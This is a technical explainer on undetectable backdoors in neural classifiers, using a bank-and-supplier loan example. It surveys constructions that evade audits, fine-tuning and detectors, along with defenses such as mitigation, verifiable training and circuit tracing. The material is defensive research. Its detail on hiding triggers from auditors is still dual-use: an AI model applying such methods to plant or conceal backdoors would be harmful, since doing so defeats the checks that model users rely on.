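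The line method is a local mitigator, which corrects one answer at a time. A global mitigator produces an entire clean model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues built one for inputs that consist of n values of +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the values. The method covers functions in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. It works as follows:

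1. Question the supplied model to find the parities that have large weights in it. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this efficiently.
2. Discard the model, and estimate the weight of each listed parity from trusted labeled data.
3. Return the weighted sum.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and both the supplied model and the best function of this kind have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025. Each weight in the model is then within 0.1 of the corresponding weight in that function. Weights that are zero in the function are at most 0.1 in the model, and the others are at least 0.2, so the defender gets the same list whatever Snoogle did. The defender takes nothing else from the model, so Snoogle has almost no influence on the result.

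Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also define security this way. The defender's output must be almost the same as the output of a clean procedure that doesn't depend on the supplied model. The clean answer may be wrong on a particular application, but Snoogle can't have chosen that error. The supplied model only has to be accurate, which the bank can check on a sample.

In the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the attacker chooses the clean function and the trigger is random. Here the attacker can choose the input but cannot control the true labels, which must have a known structure. The inputs must also follow a known distribution, which is uniform in these results. Some restriction on the distribution is necessary, because Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that a learner who must cope with every possible distribution gains essentially nothing from choosing which inputs to have labeled.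 Even a model that always answered correctly would then be no more useful than random labeled examples.

A defense is also worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. Nobody knows how to learn decision trees of depth log₂n from random examples in polynomial time, but cleaning a supplied model takes only polynomial time. The supplied model must be extremely accurate, though, with at most one error in 36n² inputs, or one in 360,000 when n is 100. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples roughly proportional to n, which many banks would already have. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and leave open which kinds of real data have enough structure for the approach.

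### Correcting answers and flagging inputs

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) asked whether a defender who can correct bad answers can do more than one who can only flag bad inputs. In their setting, an honest trainer produces a model f and an attacker searches for an input on which f is wrong.

For classification, the ability to recognize bad inputs and the ability to correct answers are equivalent. A defender who can recognize bad inputs can flag them and return f's answer on the rest. A defender who can correct answers can flag any input where the corrected answer differs from f's. This comparison doesn't work for models that generate text, because two different answers to the same prompt may both be right.

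Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial generative task in which, under several cryptographic assumptions, correction is possible but detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a level-k input is an input at least √k levels higher. Ignoring constants, a model trained on 10,000 examples can answer inputs up to level 10,000. An attacker can feed the model its own answers until it produces an input at about level 10,100, which the model can't answer. The defender can answer that input after drawing about 100 fresh examples. But encryption hides the level of half the inputs, so she can't tell which of those are too hard for the original model.

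The result concerns adversarial inputs to honestly trained models. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether the equivalence for classification still holds if the trainer is malicious. In the loan example, the bank could compare Snoogle's score of 90 with the corrected score of 50.3 and flag the application, but an honest model could have made the same mistake.

### Further training

A customer might instead continue training the model on data she trusts, hoping that a few steps of gradient descent would disrupt a backdoor with much less computation than training from scratch. This does little against most natural versions of the signature backdoor. The verification circuit stays off on every input the customer can produce, so small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output. Gradient descent only changes weights that affect the output, so it doesn't change the circuit.

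In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved more generally that anyone can rewrite a network of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, so that gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network contains three copies of the original and a final unit that outputs their majority vote. Changing a single weight in one copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit is just as stable. The copies always agree, so their votes add up to 0 or 3, and any threshold between those totals would give the same results as the 1.5 it uses. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero. The new network computes the same function as the original, but is one layer deeper and about three times as large.

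The theorem has several limits:

- It does not hide the change. Anyone who reads the weights can see three identical copies, keep one and discard the rest.
- It covers training objectives that depend only on the network's outputs. Many training runs also penalize large weights, and that penalty has a gradient of its own.
- It does not cover other ways of changing a network, such as altering many weights at once or training a new network to imitate the old one on ordinary inputs.

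Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the white-box undetectable backdoors survive gradient descent, and simple arithmetic suggests that adding a little noise to the weights could disable them. Suppose the key to a random Fourier feature backdoor has 500 non-zero coordinates and therefore a length of about 45. If the customer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every first-layer weight, the phase shift that the key causes in each feature changes by about 0.45 of a turn, so the features no longer flip together. For an ordinary input of length 1, the phases change by only about 0.01 of a turn. The attacker can't use a shorter key with the same number of non-zero coordinates, because the hardness proof requires this length. The noise doesn't remove the network's ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can still find.

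The same noise would weaken the collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues plant. In a first layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 units, it would raise the entries of Az from less than 10⁻²⁷ to about 1. People without the key can already reach about 10, so the key would then give only a small advantage.

### Checking the training run

The customer could also prevent these backdoors by controlling the random numbers. The one-layer backdoors and the one that Bogdanov and colleagues built for deep networks change only the random numbers in the first layer. If the customer fixes the data, the training algorithm and all the random numbers, a supplier who trains honestly can produce only one network.

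Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to secure the random numbers. The customer can supply them, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly. In a simple version of the joint method, each server first commits to a random string in a way that hides it and prevents the server from changing it later. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, and a public formula turns the result into Gaussian numbers. The combined string is random as long as at least one server is honest. If the supplier also provides the data, it should have to commit to the data before the servers reveal their strings, so it can't choose examples to suit the random numbers.

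The supplier must then prove that it used these numbers and followed the algorithm. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let a customer check a long computation with much less work than repeating it. A cheating supplier has almost no chance of faking such a proof. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself, but they hoped the technology would mature enough to become practical.

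The proof must cover every step that uses randomness, including any after training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker hides in Gaussian noise added to a network's weights after training, so a proof covering only the training run would miss it.

A supplier could also prove facts about the finished weights instead of the whole training run. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites the undetectability theorems as a reason to defend against backdoors relative to a publicly declared monitor instead of trying to detect them. Existing zero-knowledge proofs can show that a weight matrix is small, sparse or of low rank without revealing the matrix. But the hidden changes that *ServeGuard* addresses can meet all of these conditions, so it uses a stricter condition on the structure of the weights. Such a proof protects only against the hidden changes that its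 condition rules out.

Proofs of training work best when the customer knows what training she wants and lacks only the computers to run it. If Snoogle also chooses the method, it can write a training program that adds a signature check to the network, then truthfully prove that it ran that program on the right data with properly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder and leave it unsolved. A customer who relies on Snoogle's expertise might not recognize a malicious program if she read one. She could insist on a standard published method, but she would then give up much of the expertise she was paying for.

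## Which clean model is the comparison

A customer who cannot verify the training run can judge only the finished weights. What she can learn from them depends on what an honest supplier would have delivered, because "undetectable" always means indistinguishable from some clean reference distribution. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) treats detection as a statistical test and notes that the task is well defined only once someone specifies the possible clean and backdoored distributions.

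Honest training draws the first-layer weights of the 2022 one-layer networks from a known bell curve, which serves as the reference distribution. A pretrained network has no such reference, because its weights result from long training on particular data and nobody can write down how likely training was to produce those weights rather than others.

In May 2026, two groups extended the 2022 approach to ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues proved that their backdoored classifiers are hard to distinguish from a trained classifier with noise added to its weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues objected that training doesn't produce such noisy weights. They conjectured, but did not prove, that their own backdoored classifiers are indistinguishable from ordinary trained ones.

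| Construction | Clean reference | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one-layer networks | Honest training with random first-layer weights | Proof for efficient tests, under hardness assumptions |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Honest networks that the supplier has obfuscated | Proof for efficient tests, under hardness assumptions |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Honest training with a frozen random first layer | Proof for all tests |
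| Choudhary and colleagues | A trained classifier plus Gaussian noise | Proof for efficient tests, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary trained classifiers | Conjecture |

### A trained classifier plus noise

Suppose a layer has d inputs, and the attacker changes the weights of t of its output units. In the clean reference, each of these weights has independent Gaussian noise with variance τ² added to it. In the backdoored network, the added noise has variance τ² in every direction except a secret one, where the variance is τ²(1 + θ). The secret direction involves only k of the d inputs.

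An auditor who subtracts the trained weights and divides by τ gets t samples of either pure noise or noise with a hidden spike of strength θ. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, which the 2022 ReLU backdoor also relies on. Choudhary and colleagues assume that this problem is hard when k is at most √d and θ becomes small compared with k√(log d / t) as layers get wider. Under that assumption, they prove that the advantage of every polynomial-time test shrinks to zero.

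The proof is a reduction like those for the one-layer networks, with the samples as the added noise. The trained weights can be public in this argument, so the theorem also covers an auditor who has the original network. For a network with several altered layers, the proof switches these layers from clean to backdoored one at a time and adds up the distinguishing advantages from each step.

### Clean but not typical

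Choudhary and colleagues answer the objection that their reference model is artificial by arguing that it only has to be clean. If a noise-perturbed copy gives the same answers as a clean original, it has no backdoor either, and a sound detector must pass it. A detector that passes nearly all the noisy copies must also pass nearly all the backdoored networks, since it can't tell the two apart.

This argument works against a detector that must never flag a clean network. But the bank in the loan example wants to avoid a backdoored classifier, and it can turn down some clean ones. If honest suppliers deliver the weights unchanged after training, the bank loses almost nothing by refusing every noise-perturbed network, just as it could refuse obfuscated ones. The 2022 definition allows for this because it compares the delivered network with one trained "in the earnest, as specified by the client",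 and a client can specify that nobody add noise.

To enforce that rule, the bank has to recognize added noise. If no efficient test could tell noise-perturbed networks from ordinary trained ones, the backdoored networks would be indistinguishable from ordinary ones too. Choudhary and colleagues do not prove that no such test exists, and their argument is designed not to need this. It could be true, since training uses random numbers and leaves some randomness in the weights. But training also moves the weights toward a low point of the error it minimizes, and random noise tends to move them away again, which an auditor with the training data could look for.

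An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model can easily recognize added noise. By the theorem, subtracting the two sets of weights won't reveal whether the noise contains a spike, but it will show that someone changed the weights, and the auditor can use the original instead. This would help with the attack that Choudhary and colleagues have in mind, in which someone distributes a model through a public repository such as Hugging Face. If the model is an altered copy of a well-known one, users can compare it with the original developer's version. The bank can't do this if Snoogle trained the classifier and never released a clean version.

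Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, whereas many modern networks use smoother ones. The objection affects the arguments that the trigger works and that noise preserves the network's answers, but not the reduction to sparse PCA, which concerns only the weights.

### The margin condition

The reply also depends on the noisy copy being clean. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. Its margin is the gap between the top two scores. If those scores are 7 and 5, the margin is 2, and the answer stays the same as long as noise changes each score by less than 1. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the margin is at least some number γ on almost all ordinary inputs, and that the noise changes every score by less than γ/2.

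The tests covered three kinds of network: a small convolutional network (ConvNet), the larger ResNet-18, and a vision transformer (ViT). Each kind classified CIFAR-10 pictures, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), for a total of nine configurations. For ResNet-18 and ViT, the margin was large enough to guarantee that the noisy copy gave the same answer as the original on 97% to nearly 100% of test images. For ConvNet, the guarantee covered only 77% to 88% of images, although the two networks agreed on 97% to 99%. At the lowest rate of agreement, 97.17%, noise changes the answer on about 280 of every 10,000 images. Noise changed accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points in any configuration.

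The margin condition covers only inputs drawn from ordinary data, which excludes images with a trigger. A trigger could push images close to the boundary between two categories, where the margin is small and noise could change the answer. The margin condition alone therefore doesn't show that noise cannot create a backdoor. The experiments do support that claim for the triggers the team tried, whose success rates on the original and noisy networks differed by less than one point.

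### Nine configurations

The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. The last column shows how often the trigger still worked after 20 rounds of further training on a few hundred clean images.

| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
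| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Trigger success exceeded 93% on CIFAR-10 but was lower on most of the other configurations, and on traffic signs it varied widely between runs. Choudhary and colleagues summarize the loss of accuracy as about 1.5 to 8.5 points, though the losses in their table range from 0.2 to 9.1. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two configurations and hardly affected it in three. Fine-tuning can also mislead a customer, because after one round the CIFAR-10 ConvNet had recovered most of its lost accuracy while its trigger still worked almost every time.

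The team then ran three published detectors on ten backdoored networks and ten noisy copies per configuration. Neural Cleanse looks for a category that an unusually small change to the input can produce. FeatureRE searches the network's internal representations in a similar way, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Their average advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 respectively, and 0.12 overall.

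Even these figures overstate how well two of the detectors work, because averaging absolute differences counts chance variation as success. Over all 90 pairs, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored networks and 31 clean ones, and FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored and 28 clean. UNICORN did somewhat better, flagging 28 backdoored and 15 clean.

On some configurations, a much simpler test, measuring accuracy, would have beaten all three. The theorem's auditor could run it because she has ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, the noisy ResNet-18 copies averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both follow a bell curve, flagging every network below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored ones and almost none of the noisy copies. The auditor would need to know what accuracy to expect, which she could learn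 from a supplier's promise or a trusted original. The test would work less well on ViT, where accuracy fell only slightly.

An undetectable backdoor has to leave accuracy almost unchanged. The ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 don't meet this requirement even when compared with the noise-perturbed reference, so the experiments must differ in some way from the setting the theorem covers.

### Layers a few hundred units wide

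The likely reason is that the spike was far stronger than the theorem allows. In the ResNet-18 networks, the altered layer has 512 inputs (d), k is 22, and a network with ten categories has ten output units (t). Here k counts patterns that each combine many inputs, rather than individual inputs, because the experiments used a variant of the attack that Choudhary and colleagues argue the theorem also covers. The theorem's limit on the spike's strength θ, k√(log d / t), is about 17. The values of θ in the experiments were 419 to 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. The other two networks also exceeded their limits by factors in the hundreds.

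Choudhary and colleagues consider their values compatible with the theorem because the ratio θ/k did not increase with width across the three networks. No single width can strictly violate a condition about ever wider layers. But with ten output units and k near √d, a layer would need almost 50 million inputs before the limit reached 9,200.

An auditor who has the original weights could find a spike this strong with a routine calculation. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) gives the threshold at which ordinary PCA starts to detect a spike, which is θ = √(d/t) in this notation, or about 7 for ResNet-18. At θ = 9,200, about 95% of the squared difference between the backdoored and original weights lies along the secret direction. Without the original weights, the auditor would have to separate the spike from the trained weights, and the experiments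 don't show how hard that is.

The hardness assumption has a small flaw. When k is √d, its limit exceeds the PCA threshold by a factor of √(log d), which grows with the width of the layer, so ordinary PCA finds some spikes that satisfy the assumption. A spike of 10 would be an example at the ResNet-18 sizes. The attacker can avoid this problem by using a sparser direction or a weaker spike.

Choudhary and colleagues tuned the spike's strength to make the triggers work. A weak enough spike would escape every test, because ten samples would contain too little evidence of it, but it might also be too weak to change the network's answers. Their experiments do not include a backdoor that both works and stays within the theorem's limit.

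Even a backdoor within the limit would have no numerical guarantee at these sizes. The theorem establishes that the advantage approaches zero as layers widen, but not how fast. Choudhary and colleagues explain that an explicit rate would require one for the planted clique problem, which the usual conjecture doesn't provide. An advantage of 0.4 at a width of 512 would be consistent with everything they prove. They also don't estimate how much computation the best known attacks on sparse PCA would need at these sizes.

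If a secret direction involved only 22 of 512 inputs, there would be about 10³⁸ possible sets, far too many to try, but better methods exist. Ding and colleagues study spikes slightly too weak for ordinary PCA to detect. When the direction involves k of d inputs and k is larger than √d, their algorithm's running time grows roughly as e^(k²/d). With d = 512 and k = 100, that is about 300 million, which an ordinary computer can handle, although the formula leaves out factors that could matter at this size. Their analysis also assumes that the number of samples grows in proportion to d, while a classifier's last layer may provide only ten.

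Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2020), in *Solving Large-Scale Sparse PCA to Certifiable (Near) Optimality*, studied the related task of finding the sparse direction that explains the most variance in a dataset. Their fastest method came within 1% to 2% of a proven upper bound, taking minutes for hundreds of variables and hours for thousands. The layers in the backdoor experiments had between 384 and 4,096 inputs, so the results show that a problem can be hard in the limit and still manageable for many datasets of this size. But the method was tested on financial and medical data, and it may not work as well on weights that are mostly noise, where there may be no clear direction to find.

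### Amplifying what training has produced

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference by using directions the network has already learned. A network that tells deer from horses must have some internal direction that separates them. Their attack amplifies that direction after training by changing only the weights of the output layer, so that a trigger can more easily push a picture of a deer across the boundary.

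They tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of categories, using ResNet18 and ViT on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. In the backdoored networks, the triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images from the chosen category, with an average of about 93%. The same triggers worked on 0% to 96% of those images in the clean networks, with an average of about 53%. The table shows five of the combinations, in percent.

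| Network | Change of category | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, backdoored | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0 | 89 | 99 | 99 |
| ViT | Melanoma to dermatofibroma (skin) | 52 | 97 | 75 | 76 |
| ViT | Car to truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| ResNet18 | Deer to horse | 64 | 90 | 94 | 89 |
| ResNet18 | Background to debris (tissue) | 53 | 85 | 93 | 84 |

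For the blood cells, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the backdoor. For cars and trucks, the attack already worked on the clean network, and the backdoor added little. Eggen and colleagues conclude that training naturally produces such weaknesses.

Neural Cleanse did not identify the target category in any of the 16 combinations. Most backdoors survived largely intact when the defender removed weights, limited their size or added noise to them, accepting a loss of up to 5% in accuracy. However, limiting the size of the weights cut one backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35%.

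The case for undetectability is weaker here than in the other constructions because the sparse PCA proof needs a random secret direction, and this construction takes its direction from the network itself. Eggen and colleagues accept that a strong auditor could estimate the direction and might know how much the attacker amplified it. They conjecture that the auditor still couldn't tell whether the amplification was natural, since trained weights already vary much more in some directions than in others.

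The conjecture covers only buyers who have no clean network and can't train one. The 2022 definition has no such restriction, so an auditor may run the honest training procedure as often as time allows. In these experiments, training meant five passes through a dataset, starting from networks already trained on ImageNet. The bank might lack the data or expertise for that, but a testing laboratory with similar data could train many clean networks and measure how strongly each one separates deer from horses.

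An auditor who has only one network can still make some comparisons within it. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of categories, and the attacker amplifies the direction for one of them, so the auditor could check whether one pair stands out from the other 44. None of the defenses that Eggen and colleagues tried does this. The check might fail if natural differences between pairs are large or the attacker amplifies the direction only slightly.

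A slight amplification can make the trigger much more effective. On the ResNet18 network for blood cells, the trigger worked 19% of the time without a backdoor. A spike strength of 0.01 raised this to only 24%, but 0.025 raised it to 88% with no measurable loss of accuracy. At a strength of 1, the trigger always worked, but accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. Weaker spikes are generally harder to detect, but Eggen and colleagues do not know which strengths would be safe from detection. They say proving this would probably require a mathematical description of how training distributes a network's weights, which nobody has.

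## What the theorems say about tracing pathways

Suppose the bank and Snoogle agree on the clean reference distribution, and a theorem shows that no efficient test can tell Snoogle's backdoored classifiers from clean ones. The bank's expert might still object that she works out how a network computes its answers rather than running statistical tests, and that a backdoor has to change the answer somehow. The second disagreement is about whether the theorems apply to this kind of work.

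### Every efficient audit is a test

White-box undetectability covers every polynomial-time procedure that classifies a network as "clean" or "backdoored", whatever its method. This includes tracing circuits, training probes on activations and using another language model as the classifier. It covers that model even if nobody can explain how it produces its answer, because it is still a polynomial-time program.

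The auditor can also know everything about the attacker's method except the key. She could plant hundreds of her own backdoors, trigger them, record the activations, and train a probe to recognize the pattern. If this whole procedure takes polynomial time, it is a test A under the definition, so its results must have almost the same distribution for clean and backdoored models.

The theorem also limits audits that end in a diagram or a written report instead of a verdict. Suppose diagrams of backdoored networks tended to have noticeably more connections than diagrams of clean ones. Drawing the diagram and counting its connections would then be an efficient test with a noticeable advantage, which the theorem rules out. The same argument works for any other feature of a report that someone can check efficiently. The report may be entirely accurate, but the auditor would have been about as likely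 to write it about a clean network.

Suppose such an audit wrongly flags 5% of clean models and has an advantage of at most 0.1, so it flags at most 15% of backdoored models. If 100 models out of 10,000 have backdoors, it flags at most 15 of them, along with about 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. A flag therefore raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 3% at most, and a pass lowers it to no lower than about 0.9%.

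An advantage of 0.1 is higher than the auditor could achieve against either backdoor. For the deep network with 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer units, the limit was about 0.035, so an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 1.7%. For the random Fourier feature backdoor, the advantage is negligible, so an alarm would leave the probability at almost exactly 1%.

An advantage of 0.1 would also allow an audit that catches a tenth of backdoored models and never flags a clean one, so any model it flagged would certainly be backdoored. With a negligible advantage, an audit that never flags a clean model would almost never flag a backdoored one either.

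### What there is to trace

The constructions differ in what an auditor would see when tracing the trigger through the network. In the signature backdoor, the pathway is a separate circuit that she can read from input to output. She can manually turn on the unit that detects a valid signature and see the output change, but she can't find an input that activates it. Activation patching would assign this unit no importance, because it is off in every run she can produce.

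The Fourier backdoor has no separate circuit. The key shifts every phase by about half a turn, so a feature that contributed c to the sum contributes −c once the trigger is present. Patching that feature alone changes the sum by −2c. In the earlier three-feature example, the changes are −1.618, 0.310 and 0.248. The features that matter most for the trigger are therefore the ones that matter most for the ordinary answer. This overlap is complete, whereas Lasnier and colleagues found a partial overlap in language models.

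The Fourier pathway is nevertheless simple to describe, because it is a single direction in the input, the key s. Anyone who found s could confirm it and expose the backdoor, so the theorem implies that no efficient search can find s.

The backdoor in the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues works by cancelling the trigger's signal in the first layer. An auditor who had both an input x and its triggered version x + z could compare their activations layer by layer, but in the example with 10,000 inputs she would find no difference larger than the computer's rounding error. No unit or direction in the later layers detects the trigger, and no probe trained on those layers' activations could.

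The auditor knows where to look, because any collision has to arise in the first layer. But clean first layers have collisions too, so knowing where and how a collision arises doesn't tell her whether someone planted it.

### A backdoor with no rarely used parts

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger might look for parts of a network that ordinary inputs hardly ever activate, assuming that some part must respond to the trigger and little else. The defense for decision trees similarly rejects inputs that reach unusually deep leaves. Christiano and colleagues present an example, found by Thomas Read, that shows why this approach is harder for Boolean formulas.

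In its four-bit version, the clean formula is x₄x₃, which is 1 when both bits are 1. The backdoored formula is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means "or" and two terms written side by side are joined by "and". Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The two formulas therefore disagree only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. On the input 1110, the clean formula gives 0 and the backdoored one gives 1.

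The table traces this trigger through the six gates of the backdoored formula. The last column gives the share of random inputs that send the gate the same pair of values as the trigger does.

| Gate | Values it receives on 1110 | Output | Share of random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = x₄ and x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B = x₁ or A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3/8 |
| C = B and x₂ | 1, 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| D = x₄ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
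| E = C or D | 1, 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| F = E and x₃ | 1, 1 | 1 | 5/16 |

No gate receives an unusual pair of values. The general version for n bits also differs from its clean counterpart on only one input, and every gate receives each of the four possible pairs with probability at least 1/8. With 128 bits, the trigger is one input in about 3 × 10³⁸, yet an auditor who tried 200 random inputs would almost certainly see every pair at every gate.

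Terms such as x₄x₂ hide the backdoor. This term never affects the final answer, but when x₄ is 1, it can send a 1 along the wires the backdoor uses, so those wires are also active on ordinary inputs.

Multiplying out the formula exposes the hidden part, x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which is 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense for formulas might begin with such a step. But multiplying out doesn't always simplify a formula. A product of 50 brackets with two terms each expands into about 10¹⁵ terms, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the simplest version of every formula.

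The auditor could also compare wires that don't meet at the same gate. In the 128-bit version, fewer than one in 10¹⁹ random inputs make the wire carrying the backdoor's signal 1 halfway along while x₁₂₈ is 0. Read's formula therefore defeats a check of individual gates, but other mechanistic checks would expose it. The undetectability theorems, by contrast, cover all efficient methods of auditing.

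### What the theorems leave open

The theorems limit what an auditor can learn from the network alone. They don't cover an auditor who also has a suspicious input. The proof for the Fourier backdoor turns a list of numbers of unknown origin into a network and gives it to the auditor. It can't also give her a triggered input, because making one requires the secret. Other proofs, such as the one for obfuscated circuits in the runtime detection game, do cover this case, but they need stronger tools.

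A reference model helps only if it is a trusted earlier copy of the same network. Clean networks that the auditor trains herself don't help, because the theorems already assume she can train them.

Audits can also establish properties that clean and backdoored networks share. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described methods that use a model's weights to estimate how often it produces a rare output. These methods outperform running the model on random inputs. Such an estimate could be correct even for a backdoored classifier, because ordinary applications almost never contain the trigger and the backdoor therefore causes almost no wrong approvals among them. The bank would learn about accidental failures but not about the applicants who had paid Snoogle.

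A backdoored network may lack the robustness to small input changes that a clean one has. A verification program that never certifies anything false can't certify that a classifier with a working backdoor is robust. If the backdoor is undetectable, the program must also almost always fail to certify clean classifiers, even perfectly robust ones, because its certificates would otherwise distinguish them from backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore see undetectable backdoors as an obstacle to certifying robustness.

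### How hard it is to find a circuit

Tracing pathways can be hard even when nobody has hidden anything. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the tasks that interpretability researchers try to solve, using simple layered networks. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if, when run alone, it gives the same answer as the whole network.

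The table shows how hard several tasks are. A solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still.

| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
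| Find a small set of neurons that carries one input's answer into runs on other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

The hard tasks in the table stay hard when the network has few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also show that finding an approximately smallest circuit is still hard under all five kinds of approximation they considered.

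Finding a circuit with one essential neuron is much easier. The auditor puts the neurons in some order and removes them from the front. Removing none preserves the answer, and she can assume that removing all of them destroys it. So at some point, removing one more neuron destroys the answer. She can find one such neuron by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests in a network with a million neurons. But the remaining circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

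Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate how different the results can be. Their toy network has six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0. Here ⊕ is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six with ⊕ gives x₂, because everything else cancels. Four circuits with the same output meet increasingly strict definitions of "minimal":

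- The first five components include at least one that the circuit can't lose.
- The first three can't lose any single component, but they can lose the second and third together.
- The second and fourth can't lose anything, singly or together.
- The first component alone is the smallest possible circuit.

An auditor could report any of these as the circuit that computes x₂. When the 20-test method starts from the whole network, it guarantees only that the circuit meets the loosest of the four definitions. Hadad and colleagues need a number of tests that can grow with the square of the network's size to ensure that no single component is unnecessary.

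For backdoors, whether a circuit matches the network on all inputs or only on the given ones matters more than the circuit's size. A circuit that reproduces the network's answer on every test input can leave out the backdoor entirely. Adolfi and colleagues use the same distinction to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit passes its tests and then fails on other inputs.

Hadad and colleagues try to close this gap by proving agreement over a continuous region of inputs. They join the network and the proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to check whether the two outputs ever differ by more than a set amount in that region. On standard image networks, their circuits came with proven guarantees, while tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by testing samples.

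A signature backdoor would defeat this check. Suppose the auditor proposes Snoogle's honest classifier, without the signature verification, as the circuit, and chooses a region that contains signed inputs. The circuit and the backdoored network disagree on some of those inputs, so a sound program can't prove that they agree. A counterexample would have to contain a valid signature, which an efficient program can't forge, so the program would have to stop without an answer. An auditor who recognized the signature verification would still know that the two disagree, because valid signatures always exist.

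### Hard to explain and impossible to detect

These hardness results are separate from undetectability. NP-hardness means that no efficient method works on every network, assuming that P and NP differ, as most theorists believe. The networks people train could be easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The undetectability theorems show that every efficient test does little better than guessing on typical networks from a particular distribution.

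A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete task in the table would also solve every other problem in NP, including finding the key to a Fourier backdoor and forging signatures. It would hardly help detect the deep-network backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because even unlimited computing power gives only a very small advantage in detecting it. A fast algorithm for lattice problems could expose the Fourier backdoor without making circuits any easier to find.

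*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an anonymous, undated note with a short proof that is easy to check, shows how to turn a logic puzzle into a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose output reaches a certain threshold only if the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether a network can ever produce some bad output is therefore NP-hard. The undetectability theorems instead concern whether someone has added a backdoor, which the note points out may matter little if the model already had many triggers that nobody planted.

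### Replies from interpretability researchers

Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. They recommend looking for easier tasks whose answers are still useful, and using the programs that solve many large logic puzzles in practice even though such puzzles are hard in the worst case. This is a reasonable answer to NP-hardness, but it doesn't work against an undetectable backdoor, because the attacker chooses a distribution on which typical cases are hard.

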